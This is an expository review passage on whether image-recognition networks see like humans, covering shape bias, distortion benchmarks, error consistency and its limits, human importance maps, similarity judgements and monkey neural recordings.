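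Measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs answer with any category they had learned, the networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, on average. When they restricted the answers to the test's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Those averages imply a shape bias of 16% with unrestricted answers and 40% with restricted ones, for the same networks and images.

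Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others. Agreement between participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. In the 2018 experiment, people recognised nearly all the textures when these were shown alone, so style transfer seems to make many of them unrecognisable. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore come from people naming the only thing they could make out.

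Kim and colleagues built cleaner images, with shapes from categories such as hourglass and textures from categories such as strawberry. CNNs trained on ImageNet recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The shapes and textures came from different categories, so the gap may partly reflect how hard each category is. Still, the results show that the networks had learned a good deal about shape that tests with the original images had not revealed.

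### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the 2018 finding itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more of the picture than the shape does. The transferred texture also includes colours and small pieces of outline. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

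They also argue that preferring one cue when cues conflict is different from relying on it. A driver who follows signposts when they contradict the map may still navigate well with the map alone. To measure reliance, they removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured the remaining accuracy. Twenty people took the same test, with each image shown for 200 milliseconds and written category names in place of icons.

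The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. "Modern" means a ResNet-50 with the same design but a more elaborate training procedure.

| | Cut into 9 squares and shuffled | Cut into 36 squares and shuffled | Surface detail smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
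| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Cutting the picture into 36 squares, which breaks up parts such as ears and wheels, hurt the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shape of an object's parts, and are not inherently biased towards texture.

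The comparison between the columns is weaker than it looks, because the alterations are not equally strong. By the team's measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 36-square shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network might well lose more accuracy when four fifths of one cue disappears than when half of another does. The shuffle also adds straight edges that no natural photograph contains. Comparing people with networks within a column avoids most of this problem. Under smoothing, the basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy, ten times as much as people did.

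Part of the dispute is about words. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues called a picture filled with small bottles a "bottle texture", and said that textures in their sense could contain local shapes. Burgert and colleagues would call much of the same information local shape. Both teams found that ImageNet-trained CNNs depended heavily on small-scale detail, and that people were much less affected by its loss. The newer experiment also showed that such networks need not depend on it so heavily. Better training brought ResNet-50 much closer to people, and CLIP was no more than three points below them in any column.

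### LAION-C: distortions that the web does not contain

High scores on distorted images became harder to interpret once models were trained on images from the web. The standard test had been ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, weather effects and compression to ImageNet photographs. A model trained only on clean ImageNet photographs has not seen these distortions before the test. But the web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a vast collection of web images used to train many models, and easily found pictures that resembled those in ImageNet-C. A web-trained model may therefore do well on ImageNet-C just because it saw similar distortions in training.

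The team therefore designed six distortions too artificial to be common online, each at five strengths, and applied them to photographs from ImageNet's validation set. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the resulting images were about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C was about 40 from it. Models also did much worse on the new images, but this alone does not prove that the distortions were unfamiliar, since they might just hide more of the object.

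Nineteen people labelled 600 images each, choosing from 16 categories. They had 2.5 seconds per image, more than twelve times as long as in the earlier test, so short viewing time can no longer explain a low human score. The table compares these people with the two most accurate of the 58 models. One of those models is from the EVA-02 family, which also scored very highly on ImageNet's original labels.

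| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small photographs of matching colour replace each tile | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes redraw the picture | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% |
| Glitched: strips shift sideways and colours separate | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard: alternate squares become lighter and darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% |
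| Geometric shapes: circles, squares and stars cover the picture | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% |
| Stickers: patches from other photographs cover the picture | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 66.8% |

Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" in the bottom row is a composite of several people. Both models still scored more than 11 points above this composite. ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%, well below the average person. GPT-4o reached 54.1% on a smaller sample.

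The models' overall lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. On the first three (mosaics, lines and glitches), the best people averaged 64.0%, EVA-02 63.3% and EVA-G 57.7%. On the last three, the best people averaged 46.5%, EVA-02 70.2% and EVA-G 77.2%. A test with only the first three would have ended close to a tie, so the size of the models' lead depends on which distortions the researchers choose.

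### Is better vision now less human-like?

Li and colleagues conclude that higher scores used to indicate progress towards human-like vision, but now indicate models that are superhuman and "less human-like". Accuracy alone cannot show that a model is less human-like, because the model might use the same features as people and extract them better from a distorted image.

The sticker images are the best support for the conclusion. The stickers cover about 66% of the object at the weakest setting and about 92% at the strongest. Li and colleagues suggest that models which still answer correctly use the visible background, such as water around a hidden boat. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they say further work is needed to find out which cues the models use. One way to check would be to put the same covered objects on unrelated backgrounds. They also mention the possibility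 that some of these models had learned by filling in missing patches of pictures. Such a model could simply be good at recognising a boat from a few visible pieces.

The background explanation fits the checkerboard less well, because the object is still complete and only its brightness changes from square to square. Li and colleagues suggest that the models can process the light and dark areas separately. If so, a model may recover the same outline a person would see in the undamaged picture, and its lead of more than 30 points would be weak evidence about whether it uses non-human features.

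The team also trained a model on images with these distortions. Its accuracy on the vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, while the best participant scored 55.3%, so the images evidently contain much information that people did not use. Li and colleagues think the retrained model probably relied on different features from those people use. But the participants had practised only on other distortions, so nobody knows how much they would have improved with similar training.

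The most direct evidence on the claim comes from comparing individual mistakes. Error consistency, which measures whether two observers are right and wrong on the same items, showed only limited agreement between models and people, about as much as in earlier studies of older models. This supports the view that models did not become more human-like as their accuracy rose, but it does not show that they became less so. Only one person answered each image, so the comparison also lacks a human ceiling, the level of agreement between two people.

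A model that keeps its accuracy under a distortion cannot have depended on a feature that the distortion destroys. If it recognised Norwich terriers only by the redness of the breeder's kennel wall, it would fail on greyscale pictures. But the red wall would still be visible after adding noise or changing the contrast, so the model would keep its score. Most images in model-vs-human and all images in LAION-C are altered ImageNet photographs, so a link between background and label that exists only in ImageNet can carry over into them.

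Models that use several features are even harder to test this way. Suppose a model can recognise the terrier by its ears or by the wall. Covering only the ears or removing only the wall does not lower its score, because it can use the other cue. Li and colleagues believe that the best models now combine many cues in this way, which would explain why no single distortion makes them fail. Such a model could pass every test in this section while relying on the wall in any photograph that shows it.

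## Whether models and people make the same mistakes

A model that can switch between cues may keep its accuracy under every distortion and still make mistakes on different pictures than people do. Comparing the model with people picture by picture can reveal this, as long as the comparison accounts for the mistakes they would share by chance.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed what has become the standard measure, error consistency. Two observers label the same images, and each answer counts simply as right or wrong. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. If the observers have accuracies p and q and their mistakes are unrelated, they should still agree on a share

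c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of the images. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters, applied to these right and wrong answers:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means the observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images. A κ of 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative κ means they agree less often.

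On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the first human annotator made 76 mistakes and GoogLeNet made 102. Both were wrong on 30 photographs and both were right on 1,352, so their observed agreement was 92.1%. Two observers this accurate would agree on 88.8% of the photographs by chance, so κ is only 0.033/0.112, or about 0.30.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to interpret κ. If two observers have the same accuracy, and one copies the other's result on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest, κ equals the share copied. The annotator and GoogLeNet had nearly the same accuracy, so they agreed about as much as if one had copied the other's result on three in ten photographs.

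On the model-vs-human test, the average κ between two people is 0.43, so 0.43 is a fairer target for a model than 1.

A high κ does not prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that follow different steps but always return the same list. κ also doesn't distinguish between wrong answers, so a person who calls a bear a dog and a model that calls it a truck count as agreeing.

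Geirhos and colleagues also hold that a κ of zero implies different strategies. That seems too strong, because people's mistakes can be random slips. In the earlier example of a model that reproduces a majority vote, the model and a fourth person have a κ of zero even though they use the same features. A low κ between a model and people is better evidence that their strategies differ when people agree well with one another.

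### The upper limit

If two observers differ in accuracy, they cannot be right and wrong on exactly the same images. Suppose a person gets 72 of 100 images right and a model gets 80. The closest possible match is for all 20 of the model's mistakes to fall among the person's 28. They then agree on 92 images, against 63.2 expected by chance, and κ is 28.8/36.8, or 0.78. In general, for a person with accuracy p and a model with a higher accuracy q, the highest possible κ is

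κ_max = 2p(1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq)

The table applies this to a person who is right on 72% of the images.

| Model's accuracy | Agreement expected by chance | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 59.7% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 63.2% | 92% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 67.6% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 69.8% | 77% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 72.0% | 72% | 0.00 |

A model that is more accurate than people must have a lower error consistency (κ) with them than it otherwise could. A model that makes no mistakes has a κ of zero with everyone, the same as a model that guesses.

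This arithmetic does not show that the more accurate model uses different features from the person. A model at 95% with a κ of 0.24 makes five mistakes in 100, all on images that the person also gets wrong. It may use the same features but make fewer errors, or recognise more categories. Klein and colleagues likewise warn that a model can score as less similar to people because it is more accurate, even if it works the same way.

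They suggest testing with images that people get right half the time, because κ then equals the share of copied results whatever the model's accuracy. κ still has an upper limit, which is 0.40 if people are right on 50% of the images and a model on 80%.

The limit also applies to models that are less accurate than people, and it weakens some of the original evidence. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks trained on ImageNet with the ten people from the 2018 experiment on shape and texture. On the images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the average κ was 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people, and 0.331 between one person and another. They concluded that networks and people very probably use different strategies.

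On these images, however, the shape counted as the right answer. People named it 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18% of the time, so the network's κ with a person of average accuracy could not have exceeded about 0.12. On edge drawings, where people were right 87% of the time and ResNet-50 14%, the limit was about 0.05. The low κ values therefore mostly reflect the network's much lower accuracy.

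This problem doesn't arise with ordinary ImageNet photographs, because networks and people were both right about 96% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues still found a gap there, and the networks with higher ImageNet scores had a lower κ with people. But only two people took that test, and 96% accuracy leaves few mistakes to compare.

The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with each other in the tests with silhouettes, edge drawings and mixed shapes and textures. Agreement between two networks of different designs reached 0.793. The networks' mistakes are therefore largely systematic, so a network's random errors can explain only a small part of any disagreement with people about which images are hard.

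### Noise in the measure

Kappa depends on a small number of mistakes, so it varies a lot from one set of images to another. Klein and colleagues simulated observers with a known kappa of 0.5. Even with 400 images, the 95% interval around the measured kappa was about 0.2 wide. With few images and accuracies close to 0% or 100%, the measured kappa also tended to be too low. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, no higher than 90%.

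They then reanalysed the 52 models in the model-vs-human test by repeatedly redrawing the images at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating every score. People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. But the interval around each model's score overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data did not show which of two closely ranked models was more human-like. The overall ranking was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the original order and the recalculated ones.

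The comparison also slightly favours people. Two people usually have similar accuracies, while a model's accuracy is often far above or below theirs, and that gap by itself lowers the highest κ the model can reach.

### Blurring the test images

OpenCLIP was more accurate than people on the model-vs-human test, at 78% against 72%, but its κ with them was only 0.28. The highest κ possible with those two accuracies is about 0.84. Individual image sets have larger accuracy gaps and lower limits, but the difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 0.28 and 0.43.

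Wolff and colleagues removed fine detail from the test images before giving them to OpenCLIP, and did not retrain the model. The table gives the results and those of Imagen, the image generator that held the previous record.

| | κ with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75% |
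| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, filter fitted to maximise κ | 0.38 | 73% |

Learning to generate images seems unnecessary for this kind of agreement. Other researchers had suggested that it made Imagen more human-like, but Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it. When Wolff and colleagues added the same step to OpenCLIP, it overtook Imagen.

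Lower accuracy does not raise κ by itself. If the blur had turned right answers into wrong ones at random, κ would have fallen from 0.28 to roughly 0.24. Instead it rose to 0.37, so the blur must have shifted the model's errors toward the images that people get wrong. Wolff and colleagues found this gain across the different distortions and for almost all the models they tried. Too much blur lowered κ again.

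The best values are probably a little too good, because Wolff and colleagues chose the strength of the blur by its effect on the test images. They also fitted the filter in the last row to the same images and the same people's answers that they then used to score it.

### The match with human contrast sensitivity

The blur that worked best is close in strength to the blur in human vision. Contrast sensitivity describes how faint a pattern of stripes a person can detect at a given stripe width. The eye's optics blur the finest stripes, the spacing of the light receptors limits them further, and early neural processing weakens what remains. When a pattern appears only briefly, people's sensitivity shifts towards coarser stripes.

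Wolff and colleagues adapted a standard model of this sensitivity, based on measurements from 1979, to pictures that span three degrees of the visual field and are shown for 200 milliseconds. The blur that best approximated the model was about 2.5 pixels wide, the same as the blur that gave the highest κ. When they used the sensitivity curve itself as the filter, κ was 0.365. They did not measure the sensitivity of the people who took the test, but the agreement between two separate calculations is good evidence that the blur works by removing what people could not see.

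The original comparison had therefore given OpenCLIP more information than people. The blur lowered the model's accuracy by six percentage points, which was its whole lead over people. This supports the idea that the lead came from features people were not using, at least when they saw each picture only briefly. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing, partly because people would then make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those mistakes would be lapses of attention.

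### The frontier between accuracy and consistency

Wolff and colleagues also calculated how human-like a model could be on this test at each level of accuracy. Because they knew which images each participant had got right, they could work out which pattern of right and wrong answers would have the highest average κ with the participants for any number of right answers. Roughly, a model with this pattern is right on the images that most people recognised and wrong on the others. The best pattern overall has a κ of 0.674 and an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy rises from there to 100%, the highest possible κ falls smoothly to zero.

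The maximum, 0.674, is well above the 0.43 that people reach with one another. Each person makes some individual slips, and a pattern of answers that follows the group leaves most of them out, so it agrees with each person better than another person does. No real model could be expected to reach the maximum, because it is calculated from the participants' own answers.

Among versions of OpenCLIP, κ tended to be highest when accuracy was close to the human 72%, which is consistent with the frontier. Wolff and colleagues think that the trade-off is not only arithmetic, because a superhuman model must use features that people do not. The frontier cannot support this view, because it is calculated only from which answers were right or wrong and would look the same if every model used exactly the features that people use. Existing models are also well short of the frontier, so a future model could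 improve on both accuracy and κ.

### Forty-five models and eighty silhouettes

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) reports four models that seem to be more accurate than people and also to agree with people as well as people agree with one another. This suggests that superhuman accuracy doesn't rule out human-like mistakes.

The models had to name the object in each of 80 black silhouettes, choosing from 16 categories. The silhouettes and the answers of ten people came from the 2018 experiment on shape and texture. The people's accuracy averaged 71.9% and ranged from 59% to 84%, and their average κ with one another was 0.489. Of the 45 models, 15 were image networks, to which Athreya and Malladi added a simple classifier trained on other silhouettes. The other 30 were general models that answered in text.

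Of the thirty-four models that were more accurate than the average person, four had a κ that reached the human ceiling. The other thirty fell below it, typically at about 78% of the ceiling. The table shows those four and, for comparison, two that did not reach the ceiling. SigLIP is an image network trained on captioned pictures. The last column shows how often the model gave the ten people's most common answer, whether or not it was right.

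| | Accuracy (95% interval) | κ with people | Matches people's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% (69–85%) | 0.589 | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% (69–86%) | 0.536 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% (66–85%) | 0.510 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% (77–92%) | 0.493 | 86.5% |
| SigLIP | 83.8% (75–91%) | 0.365 | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% (72–89%) | 0.329 | 68.8% |

The upper limit does not explain why the other 30 models fell short. When a model is compared with a person of average accuracy, the limit drops to 0.489 only if the model is right about 89% of the time, and none of the 45 models was that accurate. Most of the 30 must have misclassified somewhat different silhouettes than people did, though noise accounts for part of the difference.

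For three of the four models, the interval around the accuracy includes the human average. Claude Opus 4.6 named 62 of the 80 silhouettes correctly, while the average person named between 57 and 58, and several of the ten people did at least as well as the model. These three models match people's pattern of mistakes, but 80 silhouettes are too few to establish that they are more accurate than people.

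GPT-5.4 Pro is the only one of the four models that was clearly more accurate than the average person, and it was about as accurate as the best of the ten people. Its κ is only 0.004 above the ceiling. Athreya and Malladi left out six silhouettes for which it gave no usable answer, so its κ is based on 11 mistakes among 74 images. If one of those mistakes had been on a silhouette that everyone recognised, instead of one that nobody did, κ would have been about 0.08 lower.

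The simulations by Klein and colleagues suggest that an interval for 80 images would be more than 0.4 wide. With 45 models and that much noise, a few would probably score above the ceiling even if no model's true score were above it. Successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, scored 0.431, 0.589, 0.329 and 0.389. Athreya and Malladi attribute such differences to training. They may be right, but some of the variation may be chance.

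The last column of the table gives some further evidence that the four models tend to share people's wrong answers as well as failing on the same images, though the numbers are again very small. On silhouettes where people's most common answer was wrong, a model can give the right answer, repeat the common mistake or make a different one. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated the common mistake on three more silhouettes than it got right, and the other three models did so on one to three more. SigLIP did the reverse, giving the right answer seven more times than it repeated the mistake.

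The four results count against the strict claim that superhuman accuracy excludes human-like mistakes, but they do not refute it. They are consistent with the weaker claim by Wolff and colleagues that the behaviour of superhuman models should generally diverge from people's, since 30 of the 34 models more accurate than people fell below the ceiling. The strict claim already had little support, because the upper limit leaves ample room for a model at 80% accuracy to reach the human ceiling. A model could do so by using the same features as people with fewer slips.

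Human-like mistakes should also be easiest to achieve on silhouettes. A black shape has no colour, surface detail or background, so a model can use little except the outline, which is also all that people have. A model that agrees with people about silhouettes could still rely on the background in photographs, such as a kennel wall behind a terrier. A larger test that used photographs and gave people and models the same information would be more convincing.

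### Distortions ordered by their difficulty for people

Which models make the most human-like mistakes also depends on how hard the images are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that the strengths of different distortions have no common scale, so a given amount of blur may or may not be as hard for people as a given loss of contrast. They therefore reordered 14 of the image sets in the model-vs-human test by how much each distortion lowered people's accuracy.

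They first converted each accuracy a into log odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out the values near 100%. The difficulty score of a distortion at a given strength is then

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

where l_d is the average log odds on the distorted images, l_u is the average on undistorted ones, and s_u is the standard deviation on undistorted ones. On undistorted images the average was 2.14, or about 89% right, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowered people's accuracy to 72% would therefore score about −4.3, whatever it did to the picture.

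The scores divided the images into four groups: images about as easy as undistorted ones, mildly distorted images, severely distorted images, and images that people could identify no better than by guessing. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of the comparison with models, because people's mistakes have no meaningful pattern when nobody can recognise anything.

They measured agreement with error consistency and misclassification agreement. Misclassification agreement is how often two observers give the same wrong answer on the images they both get wrong, also corrected for chance. The two measures can give different results. When contrast was very low, people agreed closely about which pictures they could not recognise but rarely gave the same wrong name. With mild distortions, people often gave the same wrong name as well, presumably because some pictures suggest a particular false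 answer. Several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement.

Xu and colleagues compared 31 models from three families. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, build up an image from small neighbouring regions. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and let each patch influence all the others. Vision-language models, such as CLIP, learn from images together with text. For each model, Xu and colleagues averaged the two measures and divided that average by the agreement between people on the same images.

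With mild distortions, vision-language models and convolutional networks agreed with people better than vision transformers did. With severe distortions, vision-language models and vision transformers did better than convolutional networks, whose error consistency fell almost to zero under strong blur and noise. Pooling all the images would have hidden this reversal between convolutional networks and vision transformers. None of the 31 models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, but all were older than the four that reached the ceiling on silhouettes.

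The upper limit on κ may account for some of the reversal, because it is lower when a model is either more or less accurate than people. Ordering the images by human difficulty does not remove these differences in accuracy. On the easiest images, models tended to be more accurate than people, and vision transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks, so with mild distortions the transformers may have been further above human accuracy. Under severe blur, many models were less accurate than people.

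That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because misclassification agreement is measured only on images that both models and people get wrong, and it doesn't have the same limit. Convolutional networks also scored very low on this measure when distortions were severe, mostly giving different wrong answers from people.

It is harder to attribute this to the design of the networks, because the families also differ in their training. All the convolutional networks had learned from ImageNet alone, while the vision-language models had learned from much larger collections of captioned images. The human ceiling is also uncertain, because only about four people gave answers for each distortion at each strength.

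## Similarity judgements, marked image regions and brain recordings

Error consistency has to fall once a model becomes much more accurate than people. Researchers have also compared models with people or animals in ways that do not depend on mistakes. They compare which parts of a picture matter, which objects seem alike, and how brain cells respond to an image. A model could be perfectly accurate and still match people on all of these. Researchers usually take many existing models, plot how closely each one matches people or animals against its ImageNet accuracy, and look at the shape of the curve.

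### Where people and models look

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used data from two games. In both, a player marks the parts of an ImageNet photograph that matter for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The partner is another person in Clicktionary, which covers 200 images, and the network VGG-16 in ClickMe, which covers 196,499. Averaging over players gives a map of how likely people were to click on each pixel, called an importance map. Players mostly marked animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the spade of a shovel, and marked little of the background.

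To make a comparable map for a model, the team calculated how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the model's output. They measured the rank correlation between the model's map and people's map for each image. Maps from two random halves of the players had a correlation of 0.66, so the team divided each model's score by 0.66. A model at 100% would match people's maps as well as one half of the players matched the other.

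None of the 84 models matched people closely. DenseNet121 had the best match, at 38%, and among more accurate models the match worsened as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate model at 85.8% on ImageNet, reached only 22%, the same as BagNet33, which recognises objects from small patches of the image and is 63% accurate. Players tend to mark the middle of a picture, and a single map averaged over all the pictures matched people at least as well as half of the models did. The match with the Clicktionary maps showed a similar decline as accuracy rose.

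A map shows which parts of an image a model relies on, but not which features it uses there. For example, a model whose map highlights a terrier's head might rely on the ears or on a fine pattern in the coat. The method also measures the effect of tiny changes to the image, and adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to these. This may partly explain why an adversarially trained network matched the ClickMe maps best in a later analysis.

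Two observers can also look at the same parts of an image and use them differently. To test this, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people the Clicktionary images with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible. Participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each image contained an animal. The researchers compared how quickly people's and models' accuracy rose as more of the object appeared. More accurate models again tended to match people less well, and BagNet33 matched best. But BagNet33 had matched people's ClickMe maps poorly, so a model that resembles people on one measure may not on another.

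### Training a model on people's maps

Fel and colleagues also developed a training method, the neural harmonizer, that penalises a model when its importance map differs from people's. In simplified notation, training minimises

λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(model's map))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(people's map))⁺ ‖ + classification error + λ₂ Σ θ²

Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several scales, so the maps must match in outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales each map to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the ⁺ keeps only the parts of above-average importance. The last term penalises large values of the model's adjustable numbers θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. If the model names a Norwich terrier correctly but its map highlights the kennel wall, the first term is still large, and training pushes the model to rely on the parts of the dog that people marked.

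The team trained four networks this way. A vision transformer's match with people's ClickMe maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0's maps became much more like people's too, but its accuracy barely improved.

The method trains models to match maps like ClickMe's, so the higher ClickMe scores are not surprising, though the team tested the models on different pictures. The vision transformer also became more like people in how it used partly visible objects, which is more informative because nobody had trained it to do that. High accuracy evidently does not force a network to rely on the wrong parts of an image. But the team did not try the method on a model as large as CLIP, so we don't know whether it would work as well on one.

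Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the original decline. Recent models may have become superhuman, or they may be using shortcuts in ImageNet. The team considers shortcuts at least as likely. The maps cannot determine which explanation is right, because they do not show whether a background is a real clue or a quirk of the dataset.

### Odd-one-out judgements

In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested whether more accurate models also judge the similarity of objects more as people do. They used 1.46 million answers from 5,301 crowd workers, who picked the odd one out of three pictures from THINGS, a collection that covers 1,854 kinds of object. Most people will pick the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but they may disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because people disagree, even a model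 that always gave the most common answer would match only about 67.2% of individual answers, while guessing would match a third.

A network represents each image as a long list of numbers before it chooses a label. The team measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their lists x and y:

similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The two most similar images form a pair, and the third is the model's odd one out.

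The share of people's answers that a model matched had almost no correlation with its ImageNet accuracy (r = 0.099). The form of the task does not explain this, because the more accurate models did better when the team built triplets from the broad categories of CIFAR-100, another image benchmark.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then compared models that differed in only one respect. Networks of different designs, trained with the same objective (the quantity that training tries to improve), matched people about equally well even though their ImageNet accuracy varied a lot. Versions of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives differed substantially in how well they matched people. Network size, usually measured by the number of parameters, made no difference. The team found the same pattern in two smaller datasets. For each, 20 people had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones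 were close together.

A model might also have the information people use but weight it differently. Suppose a model describes each picture with two numbers, how much it looks like an animal and how green it is. A frog is (1, 2), a dog (1, 0) and a lettuce (0, 1). The frog's similarity is 0.45 to the dog and 0.89 to the lettuce, so the model picks the dog as the odd one out. Multiplying the first number by four reverses the two similarities, and the model picks the lettuce, as most people presumably would.

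The team fitted a transformation of this kind to some of the human answers and tested it on other objects. It brought all the models closer to people, and those trained on captioned pictures or very large collections did best, at 60% to 61.5%. A description of the objects derived from the human answers reached 64%, so reweighting closed much of the gap but not all of it. The models represented food and animals well but did worse on sports equipment and royal objects. Agreement with people still correlated only weakly with ImageNet accuracy, at 0.222. Models trained on 400 million captioned pictures did about as well as those trained on 6.6 billion, so the team doubts that more data of the same kind would close the rest of the gap.

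Later work by the same group, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), used odd-one-out judgements to retrain the networks themselves. A "teacher" model that imitates people's answers produced a large set of judgements, called AligNet, and other models learned from them. The group then tested the retrained models on new human judgements at three levels of abstraction. At one level, the models matched 65.7% to 68.6% of people's answers, while agreement between people was 61.9%. Before retraining, the best of them had matched only about 35%, barely better than guessing. At another level, the retrained models matched 93.1% to 94.2%, while agreement between people was 89.2%.

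Scoring above the human level does not mean these models are more humanlike than people are. They have probably learned to match the group's responses, and, as with error consistency, the group agrees with each person better than another individual does.

### Recordings from monkeys

Researchers can also compare a model with a brain. In the early 2010s, neuroscientists found that networks trained to recognise objects could predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for object recognition. Networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted this activity better. This suggested that progress in machine vision would also produce better models of biological vision.

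Brain-Score, a public collection of benchmarks, is the standard test of how well a network's activity predicts brain recordings. Researchers show the same images to monkeys and to a network, and use some of the images to fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activity in one layer of the network. They then use the formula to predict responses to the remaining images and correlate the predictions with the real responses. A neuron's response varies a little each time the monkey sees the same image, so the researchers divide the correlation by the highest value that this noise allows.

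Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, applied this method to 135 networks and recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey saw its own set of 14 photographs. To find which parts of each photograph the neurons responded to, the experimenters moved it around so that every part fell in front of the neurons in turn. The networks' predictions of the neurons' responses became worse as ImageNet accuracy rose. In one highly accurate network, the units that best matched the neurons responded strongly to the background, whereas the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually appear near a face. Networks trained with the neural harmonizer predicted the responses better than all the others.

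These recordings are a narrow sample. They come from 95 neurons in areas chosen because they respond to faces, and ImageNet does not test face recognition. But Linsley and colleagues also found a decline in three sets of recordings on the Brain-Score website, so the decline is not limited to the 28 photographs.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to several hundred models. They measured accuracy by multi-label scores and took the human range from the five trained people who had labelled ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Of the models, 111 scored within the human range and four, all from the EVA family, scored above it. As accuracy increased, the fit to the monkeys' neurons first rose and then fell. EVA-02, released in 2023 and more accurate than the people, fitted the recordings no better than MobileNetV3,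 a network from 2019.

On the Brain-Score website, the models' fit to neurons' responses peaked at about 70% ImageNet accuracy, where they explained about half of the variation. Human accuracy is well above 70%, so the fit began to decline long before any model overtook people. Four models from one family are too few to show what happens above the human range.

In their 2025 analysis, Linsley, Feng and Serre also looked for model features that could explain the fit. Below the turning point, models with higher accuracy and more training data fitted the neurons better. Above it, size, training data and design made no detectable difference. They conclude that the methods that made models superhuman are unrelated to how primate vision works. They may be right, but the models above the turning point probably cover a narrower range of accuracy, which would make any relationship harder to detect.

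### Studies in which the match keeps rising or levels off

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, so that they could control the design, the number of parameters and the amount of data. They compared the networks with recordings from four visual areas, including the inferotemporal cortex. They also measured behaviour, by testing whether a network confused the same objects as primates did on 240 images. A score of 1 is a perfect match. As the computing power used for training grew, the scores followed two curves:

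behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

brain recordings: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

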